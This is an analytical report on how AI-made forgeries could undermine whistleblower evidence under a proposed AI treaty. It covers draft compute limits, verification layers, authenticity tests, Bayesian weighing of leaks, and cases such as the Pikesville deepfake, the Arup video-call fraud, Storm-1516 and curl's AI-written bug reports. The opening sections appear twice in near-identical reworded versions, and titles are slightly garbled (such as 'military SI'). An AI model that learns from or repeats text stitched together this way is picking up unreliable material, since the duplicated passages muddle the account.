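# AI-fabricated insider evidence and the verification of AI treaties

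## Insider evidence in AI treaty verification

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the development or use of artificial intelligence, much as arms-control treaties limit weapons. Each state bound by it (a party) would be responsible for the AI developers on its territory, and an international or joint verification body would check that the parties comply. Some of that checking would be done by instruments and inspectors. The rest would depend on other people, including insiders, meaning engineers, managers, suppliers, builders or officials who know of a breach and report it.

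Insider evidence could be documents, logs, images or recordings from inside an AI developer, one of its suppliers or a government. Language, image and voice models now make passable imitations of all of these at little cost. A rival state or an employee with a grudge can therefore submit a planted report, which is a bad-faith allegation that uses fabricated or altered evidence to harm a party or waste the verification body's effort.

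### What a treaty might forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft measures a training run, the process that produces an AI model, by its total FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform). It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict by present standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

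The draft also bans any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the two rules to fit together. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold but two years to reach the upper one. At that speed, 4,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in about three days. A hidden data centre is therefore the most important violation under this draft.

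Other treaties could regulate only what happens after a model is trained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, gives the example of a rule that developers must test new models for their potential to spread weapons of mass destruction before deploying them widely. A developer could break that rule in a publicly known data centre by lying about the test results or about which model it tested.

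No international agreement with limits of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist. The United States and China do have a dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held a first exchange on AI during their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within two days, both governments had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

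Few details have emerged since then. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military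 AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November has taken place. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. No verification body exists yet, so everything below concerns designs for one.

### Why the proposals rely on insiders

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for verifying rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached from outside, such as power meters and taps on the network between chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology,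 so if states signed a treaty soon, a verification body would have to rely most on insiders in its first years, before the hardware was ready.

The case for insiders is that a large secret is hard to keep. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers themselves list for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (without Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers do not define "contributor" consistently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' employees. Scher and colleagues give newer figures, among them 470 for GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. (They also count 559 names for Llama 3, where Baker and colleagues have 529, so none of these numbers is exact.)

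These are headcounts from projects that nobody was trying to hide. A party that meant to cheat would pick a small group, vet its members and watch them. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget to develop a frontier model. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer humans to talk, although managers and data-centre staff might remain. For such reasons, they call the effectiveness of the whistleblower layer "unclear", which seems to me only partly right. The headcounts make a leak plausible, but silence from insiders is weak evidence that a party is complying.

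## Insider evidence in AI treaty verification

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the development or use of artificial intelligence, much as arms-control treaties limit weapons. Each state bound by the treaty (a party) would be responsible for the AI developers on its territory, and an international or joint verification body would check that the parties comply. The body would use instruments and inspectors for some of this checking and rely on other people for the rest, including insiders: engineers, managers, suppliers, builders or officials who know of a breach and report it.

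Insider evidence could be documents, logs, images or recordings from inside an AI developer, one of its suppliers or a government. Language, image and voice models can now make passable imitations of all of these at little cost. A rival state or an employee with a grudge can therefore submit a planted report. This is a bad-faith allegation that uses fabricated or altered evidence to harm a party or waste the verification body's effort.

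### What a treaty might forbid

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a complete draft of such an agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans. Their draft regulates training runs, the process that produces AI models, by total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict by present standards, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

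The draft also bans any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the two rules to work together. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold but two years to reach the upper one. Running at the same speed, 4,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in about three days, so a hidden data centre would be a serious breach.

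Other treaties could regulate what developers do after training a model, without restricting training itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, gives the example of a rule that developers must test new models for their potential to spread weapons of mass destruction before deploying them widely. A developer could break that rule in a data centre that everyone knows about by lying about the results or about which model it tested.

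No international agreement with limits of this kind is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The United States and China have only a dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held a first exchange on AI during their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within two days, both governments had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by the end of November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

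Few details have emerged since then. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed, by Bessent's account, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge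 of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the exchange due in November has taken place. Designs exist for a verification body to which an insider could report, but no such body has been set up yet.

### Why the proposals rely on insiders

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for verifying rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use external devices such as network taps and power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so if states signed a treaty soon, the verification body would probably rely most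 on insiders in its first years, before the hardware was ready.

The case for insiders is that a secret shared by many people is hard to keep. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers themselves list for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (without Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers do not define "contributor" consistently, and the lists probably leave out many people who could notice a violation, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' employees. Scher and colleagues give newer figures, among them 470 for GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2. (They also count 559 names for Llama 3, where Baker and colleagues have 529, so these numbers are not exact.)

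But these headcounts come from projects that nobody was trying to hide. A party that meant to cheat would pick a small group, vet its members and watch them. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could leak, though managers and data-centre staff might remain. They also say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are. The headcounts make a leak plausible, but a verification body cannot treat the absence of leaks as proof of compliance.

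The number of people who could provide insider evidence depends on the kind of violation. Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments among those who would know something about an undeclared data centre. Fewer people would know that a declaration about a known data centre was false, and they would mostly be the researchers and engineers on the project and the officials who ordered the deception.

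In outline, their whistleblower programme would have the developer periodically send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verification body has secured. The visits would be in person because encrypted messaging does not protect someone who sits in front of a camera or whose computer has a backdoor. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a long conversation does not give a whistleblower away. Employees could read the developer's declarations about their own work and tell the body whether they are correct. An engineer could help without knowing of any violation, for example by reporting that her team used twice as many chips as the developer declared.

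The parties would agree beforehand that employees may disclose descriptions of a possible violation and information for investigating it further, but not digital copies of models, data or code, except through technology that keeps them confidential. An insider who followed those terms would provide testimony and leads, and the verification body would have met the person face to face. A forger could much more easily imitate an anonymous upload of internal files.

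Baker and colleagues also suggest financial rewards. Because money may tempt employees to make fake allegations against their employers, they propose in a footnote to pay only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. That should deter people who would lie for money, but not a state that plants a report to embarrass a rival, since the state has no interest in the reward.

Article X of the MIRI draft protects whistleblowers. It covers anyone, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials, who "in good faith" gives "credible information" about violations such as concealed chips, prohibited training or falsified declarations. Parties must prevent retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, against whistleblowers and their at-risk relatives and associates. Non-disclosure agreements cannot be enforced against protected reports. The verification body maintains confidential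 channels that whistleblowers can use anonymously, and parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues intend these clauses to fill a gap in nuclear safeguards, which do not explicitly protect informants from retaliation by their own governments. They mention rewards only as an option and leave them out of the clauses, because rewards might look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

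The "good faith" condition excludes planted reports from these protections, but the body can apply it only after finding that a report is fake. The word "credible" matters even more, because credible information can also lead to a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and Article X contains no test of credibility. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block a visit to its own territory. A near-identical text, *Article X* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, so one convincing forgery can do more harm under that rule.

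Scher and colleagues require the verification body to protect whistleblowers' names but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Article X does not reconcile these two duties. Both a genuine American or Chinese insider and a forger would have good reason to stay anonymous.

### What an insider might bring, and what it would prove

Different items bear on different parts of an allegation, and hardly any of them could establish a violation alone.

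| Item | What it could show if genuine | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Who knew of a project, who ordered it and what they planned | Whether anyone carried out the plan |
| Training configuration (the settings for a run) | The size of the model and the number of chips, from which an expert can estimate total FLOP | Whether the run took place, and when |
| Invoices | That a supplier sold chips, power or cooling equipment, and to whom | What the buyer did with them |
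| Voice recordings | That a particular person gave an order or admitted a fact | Whether the speaker was right, and the context of the remark |
| Photographs | That certain equipment or a certain building exists | What the machines compute, and often where they stand |

A configuration file might specify a run on 4,000 H100s for 30 days. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would use about 10^25 FLOP, ten times their limit. The verification body would have to answer three questions before it could conclude anything from the file.

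An item is authentic if the alleged person or system produced it at the alleged time and no one has altered it since. A language model could have written a purported insider file an hour before it arrived.

The content of an authentic document can still be false. An engineer may have drafted the configuration for a run that management then rejected, and people boast, guess and repeat rumours in chat logs. A party could also circulate a false memo among its own staff to see who leaks it.

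Evidence of a run may not show a violation. The run may have finished before the treaty took effect. A run that looks suspicious to a junior engineer may also have been approved, if it falls in the range that the draft allows with approval.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same item. For example, an insider might retype a real memo so that nobody can trace the copy. The retyped memo is not authentic, but its content is true. A single test may also answer only some of the questions. A detector of AI-generated text helps assess only authenticity, while a site visit might settle the other two questions even if nobody learns who wrote the file.

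Two cryptographic tools help check a file's authenticity. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same one. If a file produces the same hash today that the verification body recorded last year, the file has not changed. Baker and colleagues use this in their whistleblower programme, where the body takes a hash of the declarations that an employee reads to check that the developer has made the same declarations elsewhere. A digital signature is evidence of who signed a file. The signer uses a secret key to make a code for that file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. Screenshots and pasted chat logs usually carry no signature. Neither tool shows whether a file's contents are true, because a forged file also has a hash and a person can sign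 a lie. A thief with a stolen key can also sign in someone else's name.

### How much one document should count

Suppose that a document arrives and the body cannot settle whether it is genuine. It can still ask how far the document should move its opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

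The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the allegation is true than if it is false. If a verification body starts with a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) that a party is running a hidden training project, a document with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. A document with a ratio of 2 raises them only to 2 to 19, or about 10%. The first document might justify an urgent investigation, while the second leaves the allegation very probably false.

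Easier forgery lowers that ratio. In an illustrative case, such a document might have a 40% chance of reaching the body if the project existed, and only a 2% chance if it did not, because a good forgery takes skilled people and some knowledge of the developer. The ratio would be 20. If language models made forgery easy enough to raise the second chance to 20%, the ratio would fall to 2. A genuine document can therefore lose most of its force as evidence even though the document itself has not changed.

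The ratio also depends on more than whether the evidence is forged. An invoice for 4,000 chips, even one the supplier confirms, has a ratio close to 1 if an honest developer would have placed the same order.

Sending more documents does little to make up the loss, because someone who can fabricate one chat log can fabricate ten that agree with each other. Corroboration has to come from a source that the person making the allegation could not have controlled. Suppose the leaked document has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and an independent source then supplies evidence with a ratio of 20. The odds that the allegation is true rise from 1 to 19 (5%) to 40 to 19 (about 68%), and most of that increase comes from the independent source.

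## Documented forgeries made with AI since 2022

No AI treaty has a verification body yet, so nobody can have sent one fabricated evidence. The nearest precedents come from journalism, a school, a company's finance department, state propaganda and a contract dispute. They give some idea of what forgers produce, who believes it and how people discover the forgery. They also show that people often blame AI for forgeries that needed little or no AI.

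### The food-delivery whistleblower

In January 2026, someone with a new Reddit account posted what looked like a confession by a software engineer about to quit a food-delivery company. The post alleged that the company delayed standard deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and charged customers a fee that it spent on lobbying against drivers' unions. It also alleged that the company gave drivers a "desperation score". Drivers who readily accepted badly paid orders supposedly scored high, and the company then stopped showing them well-paid ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X received more than 36 million views.

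Casey Newton, a reporter who covers technology platforms, contacted the poster and described the exchange in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The poster replied within nine minutes. When Newton asked for proof of employment, the poster sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name obscured. The next morning he sent an 18-page paper, marked confidential on every page and attributed to a "Marketplace Dynamics Group" at Uber. The paper described the AI system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas.

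Newton at first believed the paper was real. It resembled AI research papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. He also admits to wishful thinking, since this was the kind of story he wanted to publish. For most of his career, he writes, such a paper would have seemed credible largely because of the work it required. Few people would have written 18 technical pages to trick one reporter. Now a language model can produce them in minutes, and an image model can make the badge in seconds.

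Both the material and the poster's behaviour showed warning signs. The paper supported every claim in the Reddit post, even those unrelated to the scoring system, so a document about software architecture contained a long passage on evading regulators. The poster made frequent spelling mistakes in his messages but not in the original post. He said other reporters also had the paper and asked when Newton would publish. When Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain it, the poster answered "Not really".

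Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect the hidden watermark that Google puts into the images its models make. According to Gemini, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. This was strong evidence, but the check would have found nothing if the forger had used a model without that watermark. The result also didn't distinguish generation from editing, so a real employee who used a Google tool to remove his name from a real badge might conceivably have gotten a similar one. And the test applied only to the badge, while the allegations rested on the paper.

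Newton asked a former engineer at a ridesharing company about the paper, and the engineer found various mistakes in it. The engineer explained that such companies report the results of their experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not write down sinister plans for exploiting people and evading regulators. A forger who knew the company better could have avoided the mistakes of style. The point about sinister plans is weaker evidence of forgery, because it would count equally against a genuine document from a company careless enough to write such plans down.

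Newton told the poster that he needed a name and a LinkedIn profile to continue. The poster said goodbye and, a few hours later, deleted the Signal account he had used to message Newton. That was reason enough for a reporter to drop the story. A verification body could conclude much less from such a refusal, because an engineer who risks prison for exposing a secret training run would also hesitate to give a name. Scher and colleagues allow anonymous reports in their draft treaty for this reason.

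The hoax lasted only a few days. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied that the post was about them or that they did what it described. Newton never learned who the poster was or what he wanted, and Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, assumed it was a prank. If so, a prankster with no apparent access to the company briefly convinced a specialist reporter. A state planting a report could spend far more and hire people who know how AI developers write.

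### The Pikesville recording

The food-delivery hoaxer was probably an outsider. In the case at Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, police concluded that the forger was a colleague of the victim. That makes it the closest precedent for a report planted by an employee with a grudge.

In January 2024, a recording spread online in which a school principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to insult Black students and Jewish people. Lake reports in *A school principal faced threats after being accused of offensive language* that someone had emailed it to three teachers on 16 January from an unfamiliar Gmail address. One of the three was Dazhon Darien, the athletic director, whom police later accused of making the recording. Eiswert had been investigating Darien over a payment of almost $2,000 to his roommate and had discussed not renewing his contract. A teacher who disliked Eiswert sent the file to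 news outlets, a civil rights organisation and a student who she knew would spread it.

Many people believed the clip. The activist DeRay McKesson demanded Eiswert's firing to his nearly one million followers and later conceded that he had been fooled, Taipei Times (2024) reported. Alfie Malone, a Baltimore resident, explained in the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* that he compared the clip with real recordings of Eiswert on social media, thought they sounded the same and shared it. The comparison was a weak test, since people clone voices from such recordings.

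The clip was audio only, so there were no visual flaws to notice, and it fit the racism that Malone and others had experienced. It also contained school jargon and staff names that only people close to the school would know. Investigators usually treat such details as a sign that a source has real access. This source probably did have access and used it to make the lie more convincing. A disgruntled engineer at an AI developer could do the same with project names, team structures and managers' habits.

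Eiswert denied from the start that the voice was his. Billy Burke, his union representative, thought the clip seemed scripted and noticed that it sounded like one side of a conversation, with no background noise. But when Kristen Griffith of the Baltimore Banner reported the claim that AI had produced it, her readers thought the claim was an excuse. The school district put Eiswert on leave. Police patrolled his home because of threats.

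Police identified a suspect mainly from the email account's records, which a detective subpoenaed from Google. The detective traced the IP address used to create the account to a relative of Darien, and the account's recovery phone number led to Darien himself. Police also alleged that he had used the school district's network to access OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat, as Michigan Public (2024) reported.

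Two forensic experts who analyzed the sound believed the clip was manipulated, but they disagreed about how. One found traces of AI-generated content and thought a person had added background noise afterwards to make it realistic, which is hard to reconcile with Burke's impression that there was no background noise. The other thought someone had spliced several recordings together with unknown software. Newsday later reported simply that the experts had concluded the recording was AI-generated.

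Police announced their findings on 25 April 2024, 100 days after the email. A year later, Darien received four months in jail for disrupting school operations after entering an Alford plea, acknowledging the evidence against him without admitting guilt. By then Eiswert was working at another school. When a BBC reporter visited Pikesville months after the announcement, one resident talked about the clip for several minutes as if it were real, until her husband reminded her that it was fake. Malone had just spoken to a friend who had never heard it was fake. A planted report that reached the public could likewise keep damaging a treaty party after the verification body rejected it.

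### The Arup video call

Checking a doubtful document or recording by asking to see its source on video can fail, because the video can also be forged. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had been suspicious beforehand, but the call reassured him, and he sent the fraudsters 200 million Hong Kong dollars (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

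According to a later Hong Kong government statement, police believed the fraudsters had made the video for the call in advance, using public clips and voice recordings of the person they were impersonating. The employee never had a real exchange with anyone on the screen. After giving the instruction, the fraudsters made an excuse to end the meeting and sent the rest of their orders by instant message.

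One unexpected question might therefore have exposed the fraud. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, recommends asking a caller to turn sideways, change the lighting or pick up a pencil, because fake video may break down when the person moves. These tests would expose a pre-recorded call, but they are less reliable against software that alters a face live, and its makers have every reason to fix such faults. A verification body would be safer meeting insiders in person, as Baker and colleagues propose for other reasons.

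The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. The company began its own inquiry about a week after the first contact. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Head office could settle the matter because it knew whether its chief financial officer had given the order and had no reason to lie. A verification body that receives a recording of an executive ordering a secret training run could likewise ask the developer, but the developer will deny that the order was given whether the recording is real or fake.

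### False whistleblowers in Russian propaganda

Some states already create fake insiders routinely. Storm-1516, an influence operation linked to the Kremlin, began by the end of 2023, according to *AI Risk Management Platform Uncovers Russian Influence Operation* by Alethea, a company that sells software for tracking such campaigns. The operation uses actors, forged whistleblower videos, fake news websites and AI-generated media to attack politicians and influence elections in Europe and the United States.

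Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center divides these campaigns into three stages, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. A supposed whistleblower or journalist first releases a video on a channel created for the purpose. A network of secretly managed websites then repeats the story, and finally pro-Russian officials, expatriates and influencers amplify it. Alethea notes that the repetition creates an appearance of independent reporting. The websites' reports do not corroborate one another, because one group controls the sites.

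It is often unclear how much AI contributes to these forgeries. In 2024, a video accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of misconduct. Initial reports called it AI-generated, but later analysis found that a person had impersonated the supposed speaker without AI, according to an editors' note in the AI Incident Database. United24 Media still calls the video a deepfake. A hired actor is good enough for a single false testimony, and possibly better than AI, because a test for AI-generated video should not flag footage of a real person lying.

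AI probably matters more for volume. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first quarter of 2026. That figure covers all kinds of video, so the number of false whistleblowers among them is unknown. The OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) describes a more recent campaign that used deepfakes and manipulated voices against the 2027 French presidential contender Raphaël Glucksmann, his partner Léa Salamé and the journalist Edwy Plenel. This source is an entry in an incident monitor, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated.

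Investigators can sometimes expose such campaigns with records that the forgers did not think to disguise. Alethea found that a fraudulent website in an October 2025 campaign used a domain registered six days before the campaign began. Anyone can check a registration date in minutes, however convincing the website looks, but a patient forger can register a domain years ahead.

Identifying who is responsible for a false story can take much longer than debunking it. A video online by 4 June 2025, made to look like a report by the Saudi-based network Al Arabiya, claimed that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. It soon had millions of views. A Ukrainian government centre debunked it, apparently within days, as an internal report by the people behind the video mentions the debunking and is dated 9 June.

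Journalists learned of that internal report only the following year. RFE/RL and other outlets examined a large leak from a communications platform used by staff of the Kremlin and of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company separate from Storm-1516. Internal reports and screenshots of private correspondence in the leak tied the agency to the video. RFE/RL does not mention AI being used to make the video, so the video may have been faked without it. Leaked reports and screenshots like these are among the easiest things for a language model to imitate, but a verification body that distrusted all such material would lose some of its best means of catching forgers.

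### The altered accounts in Venergy

Forgers can alter real documents instead of inventing whole ones. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a US tribunal for disputes between federal agencies and their contractors, ruled on such a case in August 2026. Venergy, a construction management company, was claiming about $4.23 million from the Department of Veterans Affairs for contract delays. During the exchange of evidence, it handed over audited financial statements. The department's expert had trouble reconciling them with information the department had received earlier.

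The board found that someone at Venergy had covered pages of contract-billing information with electronic white boxes and changed figures and commentary elsewhere. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, reports that the changes would have added more than $1.1 million to the claim for head-office overheads and more than $100,000 to another overhead item. The department alleged alterations in the statements for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Venergy called the allegations inaccurate, then produced clean copies in February 2026. The altered statements came after the two sides' cases were joined in January 2025, so the alterations were discovered in a little over a year at most.

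The evidence that AI was used in this case is thin. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who had helped prepare the documents was enthusiastic about Grok, xAI's AI model, and could have used the chief executive's account for Adobe Acrobat, a PDF editor. The chief executive did not know whether the former employee had changed anything, and Venergy had not contacted the former employee to ask. Press coverage nonetheless presented the case as an AI forgery. Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* quotes a lawyer, David Timm, who called it the first case in which a procurement tribunal found that generative AI may have manipulated documents in discovery.

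This testimony links Grok to a person who might have made the changes, but not to the changes themselves. Anyone can draw white boxes over a page in an ordinary PDF editor, and the lawyers' summary of the decision does not mention AI. Venergy is best counted as a case of editing, though AI may have been used.

An edited document keeps its genuine layout and most of its genuine text, so a detector for machine-written prose would probably find little. Comparing the document with another copy, or with other records of the same facts, can reveal the changes however someone made them. For example, a forger might take a real training configuration and change only the number of chips.

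The board punished Venergy by dismissing its $4.23 million claim. It let the company continue appealing the termination of its contract because the altered statements had no bearing on that appeal. The board also held that one falsified document casts doubt on everything else a party has produced. A verification body could adopt this principle for reports from a source it can identify, but an anonymous forger has no claim to lose and can return under another name.

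### What exposed the forgeries

In most of these cases, the decisive evidence came from outside the forged item: account records held by Google, a check with head office, figures the government already had, and the registration date of a website. A technical test of the item itself clearly succeeded only for the Uber Eats badge, which carried a watermark. Listening closely did not reliably help. Malone reached the wrong answer despite making a sensible comparison. Burke was right but could not persuade the public.

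A verification body may not be able to rely on context in the same way. Police in Maryland could compel Google to hand over account records, but a verification body would probably have no such power over an email provider in the state that planted the report.

Comparison with earlier records, the method that worked in Venergy, is easier to transfer because parties to a treaty would have filed declarations about their chips and training runs. But a genuine leak about a hidden project should contradict those declarations, since the party lied in them, so a contradiction on the main point would not help the body distinguish an honest insider from a forger. The comparison is more useful for details that a cheating party had no reason to falsify, such as the date a known building opened, and for records that neither the accused party nor the accuser controls.

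Every forgery described here was eventually exposed, so the sample is skewed. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Washington Technology that detecting AI-driven fraud depends on whistleblowers or on something "so obviously bad that a human can detect it". Forgeries with no obvious fault and no whistleblower would mostly be missing from the public record. The cases therefore cannot show what share of forgeries succeed, and they probably make forgers look more careless than they are on average.

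Forgeries that are discovered may still not become public. The first reports of the Hong Kong fraud did not name Arup, which was publicly identified only months later. Venergy asked the board to remove the allegations of manipulation from the public version of its decision. The board refused, but a company that settles such a dispute privately can keep the allegations from the public without needing permission.

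## How cheap fabrication changes the number of false reports

Nobody can measure how many planted reports an AI treaty would attract, because no such treaty has a channel for receiving reports. But companies that audit expenses, a software project that accepts reports of security flaws and a US regulator that collects tips have all published figures on what they receive. The people who misuse these channels mostly want money or credit, whereas a state planting a report would want to hurt a rival. Producing something that looks genuine has become easier for both, to a similar degree.

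### More fakes or different fakes

AppZen sells software that checks employees' expense claims. In March 2025 it found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it caught, which came from templates. By mid-May 2026, AI tools accounted for 70.8% of the fakes, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*.

This is a share of detected fakes, so it does not show whether the number of fakes grew. People who used to fill in a template may have switched to a chatbot. AppZen's chief technology officer said that fakes were still "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts. The initial zero may also be partly due to missed fakes, because AppZen began building its tool for detecting chatbot-made receipts only after ChatGPT had started to produce convincing images.

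The number of fake receipts AppZen caught rose about 30% between May 2024 and September 2025, and chatbots made about 30% of the recent ones, according to The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times. If AppZen caught 100 fakes a month at the start, none of them made with AI, it would now catch 130, with 39 from chatbots and 91 from older methods. On those numbers, AI mostly added fakes and replaced only a few fakes made by older methods.

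But Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* puts AppZen's figure for the AI share of fakes in September 2025 at 14%. At that share, only 18 of the 130 fakes would come from AI, and fakes made by older methods would have increased too. It is unclear why the two figures differ. AppZen might also have caught more fakes because it gained customers or improved its software.

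Other companies' figures are also hard to interpret. The Star reports that Expensify detects hundreds of AI-made receipts a month among millions, while SAP Concur flags about 1% of the receipts it audits as possibly AI-made. These rates differ roughly a hundredfold, probably more because the two companies count differently than because one has more honest customers.

Fake receipts were easy to get without a chatbot. AppZen claims that four websites produced more than 3.5 million fake receipts in six months, though the company has an interest in making the problem look large. A website can offer receipt templates because receipts look much alike. An internal memo from a particular AI developer is harder to turn into a template, so language models may reduce the work of producing a planted report by more than they reduced the work of faking a receipt.

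### A flood of bad reports, then a flood of good ones

The curl project maintains a free, widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In 2019 it began paying people who reported security flaws, and by mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-written junk and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. The project was then receiving about two reports a week, so the team read about 20 reports for each genuine vulnerability and found one roughly every ten weeks. In slides from early 2026, Stenberg estimated that such junk made up 30–70% of submissions, though he found the exact rate hard to assess.

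The project tried several ways to keep out false reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them did little because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

Junk reports soon nearly disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. When the project returned to HackerOne, a platform for such reports, in March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). In the autumn, Stenberg wrote in *"ignore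 the slop"* that junk had been "practically gone" since spring, although every report of the last few months had involved AI.

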